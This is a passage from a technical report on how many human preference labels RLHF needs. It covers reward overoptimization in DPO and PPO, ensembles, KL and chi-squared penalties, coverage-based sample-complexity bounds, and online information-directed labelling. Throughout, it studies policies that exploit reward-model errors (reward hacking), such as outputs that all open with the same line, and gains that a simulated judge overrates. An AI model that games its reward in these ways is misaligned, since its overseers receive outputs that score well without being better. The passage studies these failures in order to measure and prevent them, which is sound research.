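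The researchers set λ through the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many of the weighted examples influence an update. With 500 comparisons, success was highest at an effective size of 10%, or about 50 comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a substantially larger share worked better. Taranovic and colleagues conclude that larger datasets permit more aggressive updates, and suggest that the absolute number of effective examples may be a more consistent guide than the percentage. The result covers three tasks with five runs each, on datasets at least 400 times smaller than the invented laboratory's. It therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in language models.

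### Overoptimization without a reward model

Policies trained with DPO also overoptimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested seven penalty strengths with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

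Win rates rose and then fell as the policies' distance d from the reference policy grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are not enough to choose between them. Runs with a weak penalty tended to do best after a quarter of the data, and training on the rest made them worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimization.

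The researchers attribute the problem to responses that nobody has compared. Suppose one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between them and for one that gives almost all of it to C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy can drift toward a great many unjudged ones.

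### Reward-model ensembles

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, including departures into areas where the reward model is accurate. To try to be more selective, a laboratory can train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

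Suppose three reward models all give response A a score of 2, and give response B scores of 4, 3 and 0.5. B has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2, but A wins if we compare minimum scores, 2 to 0.5, or subtract half the variance from the mean, 2 to about 1.4. The last two rules are forms of pessimism, and they fit the view of Huang and colleagues that overoptimization arises largely because algorithms make poor use of the information in the labels. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO, using the rewards that several trained policies imply.

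None of these rules helps if every reward model overrates the same response. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports earlier findings that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately than when they are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Even these ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because all members shared some failures. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between members was only weakly related to error, and labelling examples with high ensemble uncertainty worked no better than labelling random ones. A laboratory should therefore be wary of using a cheap ensemble to decide which labels to buy.

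Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ensembles with new labels directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of training, and in each round a gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence, including when the reward model was trained on only the newest labels. That reward model had the same number of labels as the one in the first round, so the freshness of the labels must account for much of the improvement.

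Training one reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking their minimum both worked much better, and by the fourth round came close to the single model trained on all the labels. These models are all tiny, and ensembles of larger ones might do better still, but this evidence suggests that a laboratory should pool its labels before paying to run several reward models.

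The gains flattened after three rounds, roughly as Gao and colleagues had predicted. In their formula, splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds, with new labels in each, adds b·d·log k to the final score, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

Wolf and colleagues also found that when each round continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimized policy did not recover, even with a newer reward model. Restarting from the reference policy every round avoided this. For a laboratory that always builds on its latest model, overshooting the peak therefore does more harm than the table above implies, and it makes sense to stop a little short.

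### Testing whether the peak has been reached

Training with several penalties and comparing the results is the most direct way to find out whether conservatism hurts performance. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The policy repeatedly generated new pairs of stories, a language model picked the better story in each pair, and DPO trained the policy on those choices. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results.

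As the penalty β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the best rating in each run rose from 357 to 1122 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means winning about 99% of comparisons. β = 0.02 slightly outperformed 0.01, but the weakest penalty did best, so the sweep did not find the peak. The sweep ran for only 260 training steps, and a longer run at the weakest penalty might have passed the peak.

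It is also uncertain whether people would agree with the ratings. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on stories by human writers, and nobody checked its ratings of the trained models' stories. In one of the paper's other runs, 94% of the outputs at the highest-rated point began with the same line. When a second AI judge compared the highest-rated outputs from two training recipes, it chose the output from the recipe the gold judge rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases.

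The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for human judging. Raychev and colleagues found that a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the quality of the resulting policy and either accuracy on comparisons or training loss.

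People therefore need to judge the trained policies' responses. The hypothetical laboratory could train policies at five penalties, each about a third of the one before, and ask annotators to compare each policy's responses to new prompts with those of the policy trained at the next higher penalty. If the penalty acts like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, five checkpoints from a single weakly penalized run would work almost as well and save most of the computing.

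The samples can be fairly small, but annotator error limits how small. When annotators agree with each other 63% of the time, a policy that is truly better on 60% of prompts wins only about 55% of the recorded comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the laboratory would miss such a difference half the time. With 1,000, the margin is about 3 points. Comparing four pairs of neighboring policies 1,000 times each costs $5,200 at $1.30 a label, or 2% of the budget, and about $16,000 for long answers at $4.07 a label.

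The only dependable way to find the peak is to train past it. Extrapolating from the early part of the curve would save money, but the estimate is too imprecise. For best-of-n sampling, R/d should fall in a straight line as d increases, so two measurements are enough to estimate a and b. In the illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.1, exact measurements at distances of 2 and 3 would give the true peak at 5. But even if the annotators made no mistakes, 1,000 comparisons with the starting policy at each distance would leave a margin of error of about 0.1 on b. The data would be consistent with a peak at 3 or with no peak at all.

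Someone should also read a batch of responses from each policy, because an annotator who sees one pair at a time can't tell when nearly every story opens with the same line.

If the weakest penalty gives the best results, the policy has not reached its peak, and the laboratory should loosen the penalty further before it buys any labels. If a middle setting is best, the reward model is limiting the policy. New labels would help, and so might a larger reward model fitted to the old ones. After either change the laboratory needs to repeat the sweep, because the best penalty will have changed. If the strongest penalty is best, training against the reward model makes the policy worse almost from the start. This is a real possibility for the invented laboratory, because its 200,000 labels all describe an earlier model's responses.

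## How many labels theory says are needed

Training at several penalties shows whether the existing labels limit the policy, but not how many more would help. In statistical theory, this is a question of sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. In RLHF, the samples are comparisons, and the error is usually how far the trained policy's expected reward falls below that of the best policy.

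Halving the error takes four times as many labels if the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and twice as many if it shrinks like 1/n. In both cases, the error is also multiplied by a factor that depends on which responses the labels cover. For language models, this factor can matter more than the rate.

### When the best response is missing from the data

Suppose a reference policy has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives A with probability 50%, B with probability 49.99% and C with probability 0.01%, and C is the best of them. A laboratory samples 1,000 pairs of responses and has people compare the two in each pair. C has an 82% chance of appearing in none of the pairs. In that case, the labels would look the same if C were the worst response, so no analysis of them could show whether to use C.

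The coverage coefficient puts a number on this problem. Huang and colleagues define it, for a policy π, as

cov(π) = the average, over π's own responses, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2 for a policy that always gives A and 1/0.0001 = 10,000 for one that always gives C. In the standard offline guarantees, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to this coefficient, so learning from such data that C is good takes about 5,000 times as many labels as learning that A is good.

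The laboratory could avoid most of this labeling with new queries, by having a model write C and asking people to compare it with A. If C is one point better, 73% of people prefer it, and the majority of 25 such comparisons would be right more than 99% of the time. If the pairs were instead sampled from the reference policy, only one in 5,000 would include C, so collecting 25 of them would take about 125,000 comparisons. However, the laboratory has to think of trying C, so online methods need some way to explore.

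### Coverage in real language models

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove an offline guarantee in which the error shrinks like the square root of coverage divided by n, but argue that real language models are unlikely to have good coverage. They note that in the training runs of Bai and colleagues, the trained policy's probability for its responses came to be, on average, more than e^25 times the starting model's. They also used Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model to collect data for aligning the 2-billion-parameter one, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models over 15,000 prompts.

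KL is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so the coverage coefficient is at least e^KL. A policy at a KL of 25 from the one that produced the data has a coefficient of at least 72 billion. At a KL of 456.4, the coefficient has at least 199 digits. These numbers are so large because KL adds up over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. For a 400-token response, a KL of 456.4 is only about 1.1 per token.

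This is strong evidence that old data rarely contain the particular responses a new policy would give, but weaker evidence that the data are uninformative about those responses. Two answers can share almost no sentences and still be alike in everything that determines their quality, so a label on one can help predict the quality of the other. Ye and colleagues' coefficient allows for this by comparing the preference model's squared error on the target policy's responses with its average squared error on the labelled ones. It can stay small even when probability ratios are enormous. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that if the reward is a weighted sum of d features of a response, well-chosen data bring a coefficient of this kind down to roughly d.

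Real reward models probably fall somewhere between these cases. Offline training improves language models, which would hardly be possible if every response needed its own labels. But the labels give a reward model no information about how to score a quality that never varied among the labelled responses.

### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

When coverage is uneven, pessimism lets a laboratory safely use the well-covered part of its data. Xiong and colleagues analyze a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. They measure a policy's uncertainty by how far its average features lie from a reference point, giving more weight to directions that few comparisons have tested. Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the estimated reward before it optimizes. The resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the amount subtracted for that other policy. It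 therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the labels cover well, even if the laboratory doesn't know in advance which policy that is.

The method has two versions. One subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in a policy's average features, and the other subtracts a separate penalty for each response. The first version has a tighter guarantee. It also ensures that the trained policy scores no worse than the reference policy, however poor the coverage, if the laboratory measures uncertainty relative to that reference. The second version is easier to use because standard reinforcement-learning software can optimize the adjusted scores directly.

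Without pessimism, an algorithm needs coverage of every policy it might choose by mistake. Suppose C in the earlier example is no better than A and B, but the reward model overrates it by a point. The laboratory would be content with A, which has a coverage coefficient of 2, but the algorithm's guarantee depends on C's coefficient of 10,000.

Huang and colleagues show why a KL penalty often fails to prevent the mistake. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, and that logarithm is only 9.2 for a policy that always gives C. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy under the penalized objective raises C from 0.01% of responses to 69%.

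Their alternative adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. The average of that ratio over the policy's responses is the coverage coefficient, so the penalty directly measures how poorly the data support the policy. In DPO, this is a one-line code change that replaces the logarithm of each ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. In the example, C rises from 0.01% to only about 0.09%. But if C really were a point better, the policy would miss almost all of that gain, and the labels aren't enough to tell whether it is.

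The guarantee for this method concerns the true reward, with no penalty subtracted. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall from a comparison policy is at most

√(cov/n) + β × cov + 1/(β × n)

where cov is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The middle term grows when the penalty is too strong and the last one when it is too weak. At the best β, the total is proportional to √(cov/n).

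That β depends on the coefficient of a policy the laboratory has not yet found, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every comparison policy at once but weakens the guarantee to cov/√n. With a coefficient of 100 and 10,000 labels, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1. KL regularization alone can do worse, and the researchers construct a case in which DPO either overoptimizes or is unacceptably conservative at every β.

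### Exploration with new labels

A laboratory that can buy labels during training can go beyond what its old data cover. In Xiong and colleagues' online method, one policy gives the best responses according to the current reward estimate. A second policy, the "enhancer", gives responses whose scores are as uncertain as possible relative to the first policy's, within a limit on the KL divergence between the two. People compare one response from each policy, and the laboratory refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.

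After roughly d rounds, at least one of the policies is within ε of the best possible value of the penalized objective. The total number of labels is at most about

d² / (γ²ε²)

The initial dataset needs no coverage. The factor γ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest score difference the analysis allows. When that difference is large, γ is small, because people nearly always choose the same response and each choice gives little information about the size of the difference.

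The number of labels needed depends on d, the complexity of the reward, not on the complexity of the language model. For example, judging whether a reply is polite may take few features even if writing a polite reply takes many. Xiong and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of training a separate reward model over methods such as DPO.

The enhancer is the weak point, because there is no exact formula for a neural network's uncertainty. Laboratories can use substitutes, such as the best of several sampled responses, an earlier checkpoint, or the same model with more random sampling. These may well help, but the guarantee does not cover them.

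If the old dataset is already diverse, the laboratory can skip the enhancer and take the second response from the reference policy. The analysis of this hybrid method assumes about as many old labels as new ones. Xiong and colleagues note that Llama 2 had this balance, with 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million of Meta's own. The invented laboratory would have it too if it spent its whole budget on labels at $1.30 each, though its old labels may not be diverse enough.

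### A faster rate under a KL penalty

The guarantees so far shrink like 1/√n. Zhao and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can improve this to 1/n. Let η = 1/β, so that a large η means a weak penalty. (Papers differ on which of the two symbols stands for the penalty weight.)

The improvement comes from how errors in the estimated scores affect a penalized policy. A policy trained without a penalty always gives the response with the highest estimated score, so an error of δ in a score can lower quality by up to δ. A penalized policy only shifts some probability toward the overrated response. The penalized objective is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small shift lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. For two equally likely and equally good responses, the loss on this objective is about ηδ²/8. With η = 1, an error of 0.4 gives a loss of about 0.02, and an error of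 0.2 gives about 0.005. Quadrupling the labels halves δ, which cuts the loss to a quarter and gives the 1/n rate.

Zhao and colleagues reach this rate by buying labels in two stages:

1. The laboratory buys about η²k comparisons of the reference policy's responses, where k measures how well those responses cover the reward function. This is enough to estimate every score to within about 1/η.
2. It trains an intermediate policy on those labels, buys about η/ε comparisons of that policy's responses, and fits the final reward model to both sets.

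The coverage coefficient k affects only the first stage, so the total number of labels is η²k + η/ε. Zhao and colleagues' bound, which uses a different coverage condition, multiplies the coverage coefficient by η/ε. If η = 2, the coverage coefficient is 100 and the target error ε is 0.01, adding gives 400 + 200 = 600 labels, and multiplying gives 20,000. Both figures omit constants, and the two conditions measure coverage differently, so the comparison shows only why adding is better.

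The scheme also suits laboratories because it needs only one intermediate model instead of a new one for every batch of labels, and collecting them takes weeks.

The faster 1/n rate applies only when the error ε is small enough relative to the penalty. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, on the hardest problems, any algorithm needs at least the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε² labels, up to constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward. The smaller is η/ε only when ε is below 1/η, which equals β. The 1/n rate therefore begins once the error is below about 0.1 at β = 0.1, and would begin below about 0.001 at the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used.

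Above that threshold, the ordinary rate applies. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves a weak-penalty bound for learning from repeated trials with K possible responses. In this bound, the total shortfall over T trials grows like √(KT), so the average shortfall per trial shrinks like √(K/T). For fixed data, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a fast bound and a slow one, and the slow one does not depend on the penalty.

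### Learning without optimism or pessimism

Some later results don't need uncertainty estimates. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and train the policy that maximizes the penalized objective under that model. This is called greedy sampling because it uses the estimated reward as it stands, without adding to it for exploration or subtracting from it for caution. They prove that the error on the penalized objective shrinks like 1/n for fixed data, and that the total shortfall in online training grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

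The proof relies on a limit that the KL penalty places on the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy gives every response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Every response the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some probability, and data from the reference policy cover every policy that training could produce. But the limit and the guarantee both loosen exponentially as the penalty weakens. Offline training needs 6η × e^(2η+1) labels, multiplied by factors for coverage, the complexity of the reward and the target error.

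| Penalty weight β | Largest probability ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio with chi-squared added (approximate) | Label multiplier, offline greedy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 6 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 | 79 billion |

At β = 1 the result could be useful. At β = 0.1 it offers no practical assurance, but it is an upper bound, and a method may need far fewer labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues' simulations don't show how many fewer, because they set η to 1 and used only six possible responses. In those simulations, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as methods that explore deliberately, with a slightly larger total shortfall. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes one of the other factors from the analysis, the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits the old data can still be wrong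 about new data.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) extends the offline result to games. Games are useful for modeling preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of scores can produce. Two policies, each under a KL penalty, compete to give the response that people prefer, and the goal is to find a policy that no opponent can exploit. Earlier work on this problem used pessimism and reached a rate of 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues fit the preferences by least squares, solve the resulting game as if the fit were exact, and prove a rate of 1/n.

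Their multiplier is proportional to η + η³, which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,010 at β = 0.1. This grows far more slowly than an exponential, but it requires a stronger condition on the data. The labels must cover the best policy against every possible opponent, including one that always gives a rare response such as C. In effect, the laboratory must solve much of the coverage problem before it can apply the theorem.

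### Whether these results contradict the case for pessimism

Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is too weak, but the later papers find that a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary. Both conclusions can be right because the papers measure error differently. Huang and colleagues measure the loss of true reward, while the later papers measure the loss on the penalized objective, which penalizes departures from the reference policy even if the new responses are better.

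In the three-response example, suppose that C is a point better than A and B, and that β = 1. Even with perfect knowledge, the best penalized policy gives C only 0.027% of the time. A laboratory that never learns about C and keeps the reference policy scores less than 0.0001 below that policy on the penalized objective, so someone applying a theorem about that objective would be correct to call its training almost perfect. Yet its true reward is nearly a full point lower than if it always gave C.

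Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, make the same distinction for labels randomly altered to protect annotators' privacy. They contrast earlier bounds on the unpenalized objective, which shrink like 1/√n, with their own 1/n bound on the penalized one. They prefer the penalized measure because it matches what the algorithm optimizes. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a laboratory that buys labels to get better responses needs the unpenalized measure.

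### The error that the fast rate leaves out

The fast rate can be turned into a bound on true reward by adding back what the penalty gives up. Let J(π) be a policy's true expected reward, and let

Q(π) = J(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/η

be the penalized objective. Suppose that training on n labels produces a policy π̂ whose Q is within ηD/n of the highest possible value, where D combines the complexity of the reward with the coverage of the data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues' offline bound has this form. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward, and let L be its KL from the reference policy. Then

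J(π̂) ≥ Q(π̂) ≥ Q(π*) − ηD/n = J(π*) − L/η − ηD/n

The first step holds because KL is never negative, and the second because the highest possible Q is at least Q(π*). The shortfall in true reward is therefore at most

ηD/n + L/η

The first term is the error from having too few labels, which grows as the penalty weakens. The second is the reward that the penalty gives up. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(Ln/D), where it comes to

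2√(LD/n)

This is the slow rate again. If a laboratory keeps its penalty fixed, the first term shrinks at the fast rate, but the second term never shrinks.

For example, if L = 4 and D = 100, the best η with 10,000 labels is 20, which is a penalty weight of 0.05, and the error is 0.4. Quadrupling the labels to 40,000 halves the best penalty weight to 0.025 and the error to 0.2.

| Labels | Error at β = 0.05 | Error at β = 0.025 |
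|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

As on Gao and colleagues' curves, more labels and a looser penalty work best together. Here, adding labels alone gives three quarters of the improvement. At β = 0.05, the error would stay above 0.2 however many labels the laboratory bought. Because these formulas drop constants and logarithmic factors, only the ratios between the numbers are informative, and 0.4 does not predict any model's error.

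The values of L and D are invented. If each prompt has a single best response, L is the logarithm of one over that response's probability under the reference policy, averaged over prompts. L is 4 if the reference policy gives the best response about 1.8% of the time, and it would be 9.2 for response C in the earlier example. A better starting model lowers L and so reduces the number of labels needed, just as a simpler reward or better coverage would.

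The derivation treats D as independent of η, which is plausible if the reward model generalizes well to new responses. If D instead grows like e^(2η), as in the offline greedy bound, the laboratory can loosen the penalty only slowly as n grows. The best η is then roughly half the logarithm of n, and the error shrinks like 1/log n. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 labels would cut the error by about 13% instead of 50%.

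Aouad and colleagues' √(log M) rule for M comparisons is closer to this second case, because it assumes that labels are informative only about the responses in the dataset, while a fixed D assumes that they reveal a general pattern that applies to other responses too. The value of additional labels therefore depends heavily on how well the reward model generalizes, which the bounds assume rather than prove.

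### What a budget holder can take from the bounds

The bounds are most useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows as the target error falls. Under the slow rate, the invented laboratory's $260,000 would again cut its error by only 29%. Halving the error would take 600,000 more labels, or $780,000 at $1.30 each. Both estimates assume that the new labels are as informative as the old ones.

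Coverage affects this exchange rate directly. In a bound proportional to √(cov/n), n/cov acts as the effective number of labels. If the old labels had a coverage coefficient of 100 for the policy the laboratory wants, and fresh ones had a coefficient of 2, then 4,000 fresh labels, costing $5,200, would give the same bound as all 200,000 old ones. No one knows the true coefficients for a real model, but the example shows why a laboratory should first ask which responses its new labels will cover.

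Randomly flipped labels also reduce the effective number of labels. In Wu, Thareja and colleagues' analysis, the reduction follows the same formula as the earlier correction for annotators' mistakes.

We cannot calculate how many labels are needed from these bounds. With d = 100 features and a target error of 0.1, Xiong and colleagues' online formula gives 26 million labels if the γ factor allows score differences of up to 1 point, and 23 billion if it allows 5. The formula leaves out constants, describes the worst problem that fits its assumptions, and depends on d, which nobody knows for a neural reward model. Chen and colleagues note that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

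The theorems also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, and most assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Under those assumptions, enough labels on well-chosen comparisons eliminate every error. A reward model that cannot represent what people value would keep some systematic errors however many labels the laboratory bought.

A laboratory can measure its own learning curve without knowing the constants. It could train on a random 50,000 of its labels and then on all 200,000, choosing the best penalty each time, and have people compare the two policies. If the error shrinks like 1/√n, it halves between the two runs, so the second run's gain over the first equals all the gain still available from more labels of the same kind. Doubling the dataset would bring 29% of that gain. If quality instead rises with the logarithm of the number of labels, doubling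 would bring 50% of the gain between the two runs, and each later doubling would add the same amount. A third run on 12,500 labels would help distinguish the two cases. Going from 12,500 to 50,000 labels should improve quality twice as much as going from 50,000 to 200,000 under the first rule, and by the same amount under the second.

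## What fresh labels gain over a fixed dataset

A learning curve shows what more labels of the old kind would add, but fresh labels may add more. Asghari and colleagues measured the difference by running four training procedures with the same prompts, the same starting model and the same simulated annotator.

The starting model was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through RLHF. Each label used a new prompt from a pool of 200,000 on writing, coding, mathematics, summarization and other tasks. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked each winner at random, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

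The same simulator graded the results. For each of 1,000 prompts kept out of training, it estimated the probability that a person would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

### Four ways to collect labels

| Procedure | Responses the annotator compares | Reward model | Pairs the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pair from the starting model | Fitted once | Random pair |
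| Periodic | Random pair from the latest round's policy | Refitted every 25,600 labels | Random pair |
| Online | Random pair out of 16 from the current policy | Adjusted every 64 labels | Labelled pair, plus high- and low-scoring responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Most informative pair out of 16 from the current policy | Adjusted every 64 labels, with a model of its uncertainty | Same as online |

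Periodic training is identical to offline training until its first round ends, and 200,000 labels allow only about eight rounds. Shorter rounds work better, but retraining both models from scratch each time then takes too much compute. The online procedures avoid this problem.

The online procedures train the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model (last column of the table). This pair gives a clearer signal than a random pair and requires no labels. A laboratory could do the same with a fixed reward model, so some of the gap between offline and online training may come from better use of the reward model rather than from fresh labels. The comparison between online and information-directed training is cleaner because both update the policy in the same way.

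### One step of information-directed exploration

The information-directed procedure performed best. It repeats this step:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, choosing each token at random from the five most probable so that the responses vary.
2. The 16 responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 small networks attached to the reward model, called heads, estimate the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other.
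3. For each prompt, the pair with the highest variance among the 100 estimates goes to the annotator. This produces 64 labels.
4. The reward model's main score learns from the 64 labels, and then each head does.
5. The policy learns from the updated reward model, first on the 64 labelled prompts and then on 64 new prompts that need no labels.

High variance among the heads is different from an average prediction near 50%. Suppose all 100 heads rate two responses as equally good, each predicting a 50% probability that the first is preferred. The variance is zero, and a label would be little more than a coin toss. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

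One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Of the response pairs, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, had the lowest variance, while "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest.

This works only if the heads disagree where labels are scarce. Each head therefore adds the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training makes the heads agree on responses like those already labeled, while the fixed networks keep their outputs different elsewhere. The heads share the rest of the reward model, so they add less than 5% to its size.

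In the fifth part of the step, the policy trains on four ordered pairs per prompt, so 64 labels support updates on 512 pairs. This may be why the reward model matters so much. When the team updated the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, the results were somewhat better than offline training but not competitive with online training.

### The affirmative nudge and the moving anchor

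Asghari and colleagues call the small constant that kept online training from collapsing an affirmative nudge. For an ordered pair, let p be the reward model's probability that the first response wins. Training changes the log-probability of that response with weight

p − ½ + ε

where ε is the nudge. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better response gets a weight of 0.2 and the worse one, when the pair is reversed, gets −0.2. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, the weights become 0.25 and −0.15.

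The nudge plausibly helps because it stops the two weights from canceling. Without it, the policy can widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely and drift toward responses that were never judged, as it can in DPO. The nudge pushes the policy slightly toward whatever it has just written. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint could also avoid the collapse, but both gave worse results.

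The running average that replaces the starting model in the KL penalty, called the anchor, follows this rule:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × new policy

If η were 0.99 and the policy moved at a steady pace, the anchor would trail it by 99 updates, and the penalty would limit how fast the policy moves. This suits online training, because new labels keep correcting the reward model on the responses the policy has moved toward. With a fixed set of labels, the reward model would not be corrected, and even a slow policy could drift far into responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

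### What the tenfold gain measures

Information-directed exploration matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000, or about 310 batches. The gain is large, but a laboratory with old labels faces a slightly different question.

Both approaches in the experiment started without any labels, whereas the hypothetical laboratory already has 200,000 comparisons. Its reward model may have already learned the easy lessons, such as that people dislike wrong answers, in which case its next 20,000 labels would add less than the first 20,000 did in the experiment. On the other hand, the laboratory's existing labels are probably less useful than the experiment's offline labels, because they compare outputs from an earlier model rather than from the one that training starts from.

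The offline baseline is also weaker than common practice. Companies that collect labels in rounds, as Anthropic and Meta have done, already run something like the periodic procedure, so they should expect less than a tenfold saving from switching to information-directed exploration.

The simulated annotator is a more serious limitation. Its choices exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward models assume, without the fatigue or shifting standards of human annotators. It also both labels the training data and grades the results, so a policy can raise its win rate either by writing better responses or by learning what the simulator overrates. Online training may benefit more from this overrating, since it keeps learning how the simulator reacts to its newest responses. When Bai and colleagues trained models online, crowdworkers' ratings improved less than the reward models predicted.

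Results for a 9-billion-parameter policy may not carry over to a much larger one. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A stronger policy has less to learn from the same reward model, so a laboratory with a large policy may need a larger reward model to get full value from its labels.

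### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. This figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the experiment. They fitted each procedure's win rate w after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each procedure. The exponent b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. Let ρ be the online exponent divided by the offline one. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the matching number of offline labels grows like n^ρ, so the gain in data efficiency grows like n^(ρ − 1).

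Going from 20,000 to a million labels is a 50-fold increase. For the gain to grow 100-fold over that range, from 10 to 1,000, 50^(ρ − 1) has to equal 100, which makes ρ about 2.2. The projection therefore holds only if the online exponent is more than twice the offline one and both stay constant.

| Online exponent relative to offline | Gain at 1 million online labels | Offline labels needed to match |
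|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71-fold | 71 million |
| 2 | 500-fold | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000-fold | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500-fold | 3.5 billion |

All five rows start from the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the projected gain. It would be about 460-fold if the offline exponent were 10% higher than fitted, and about 2,600-fold if it were 10% lower. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many, and the curve may not keep its shape over that range.

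The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, which it probably can't. If the starting model already answers the question about drinking water correctly in one word, a better model can only tie, and a tie counts as 50%. If a tenth of all prompts were like this, the win rate could never pass 95%. The two procedures might also level off at different win rates. If offline training leveled off at a lower one, no number of offline labels would match the online result, so the gain would have no finite value.

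The result at 20,000 labels was measured, though in simulation, so it deserves some weight in a budget. The thousandfold figure deserves almost no weight because it depends on the fitted exponents. It suggests that the advantage of online labels grows as a laboratory collects more of them, but that conclusion depends on the same exponents.

### New responses without new labels

A laboratory can get part of the benefit of online training from the labels it already has. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" to mean that the policy learns from its own new responses and a fixed preference model judges them. A preference model predicts which of two responses a person would choose.

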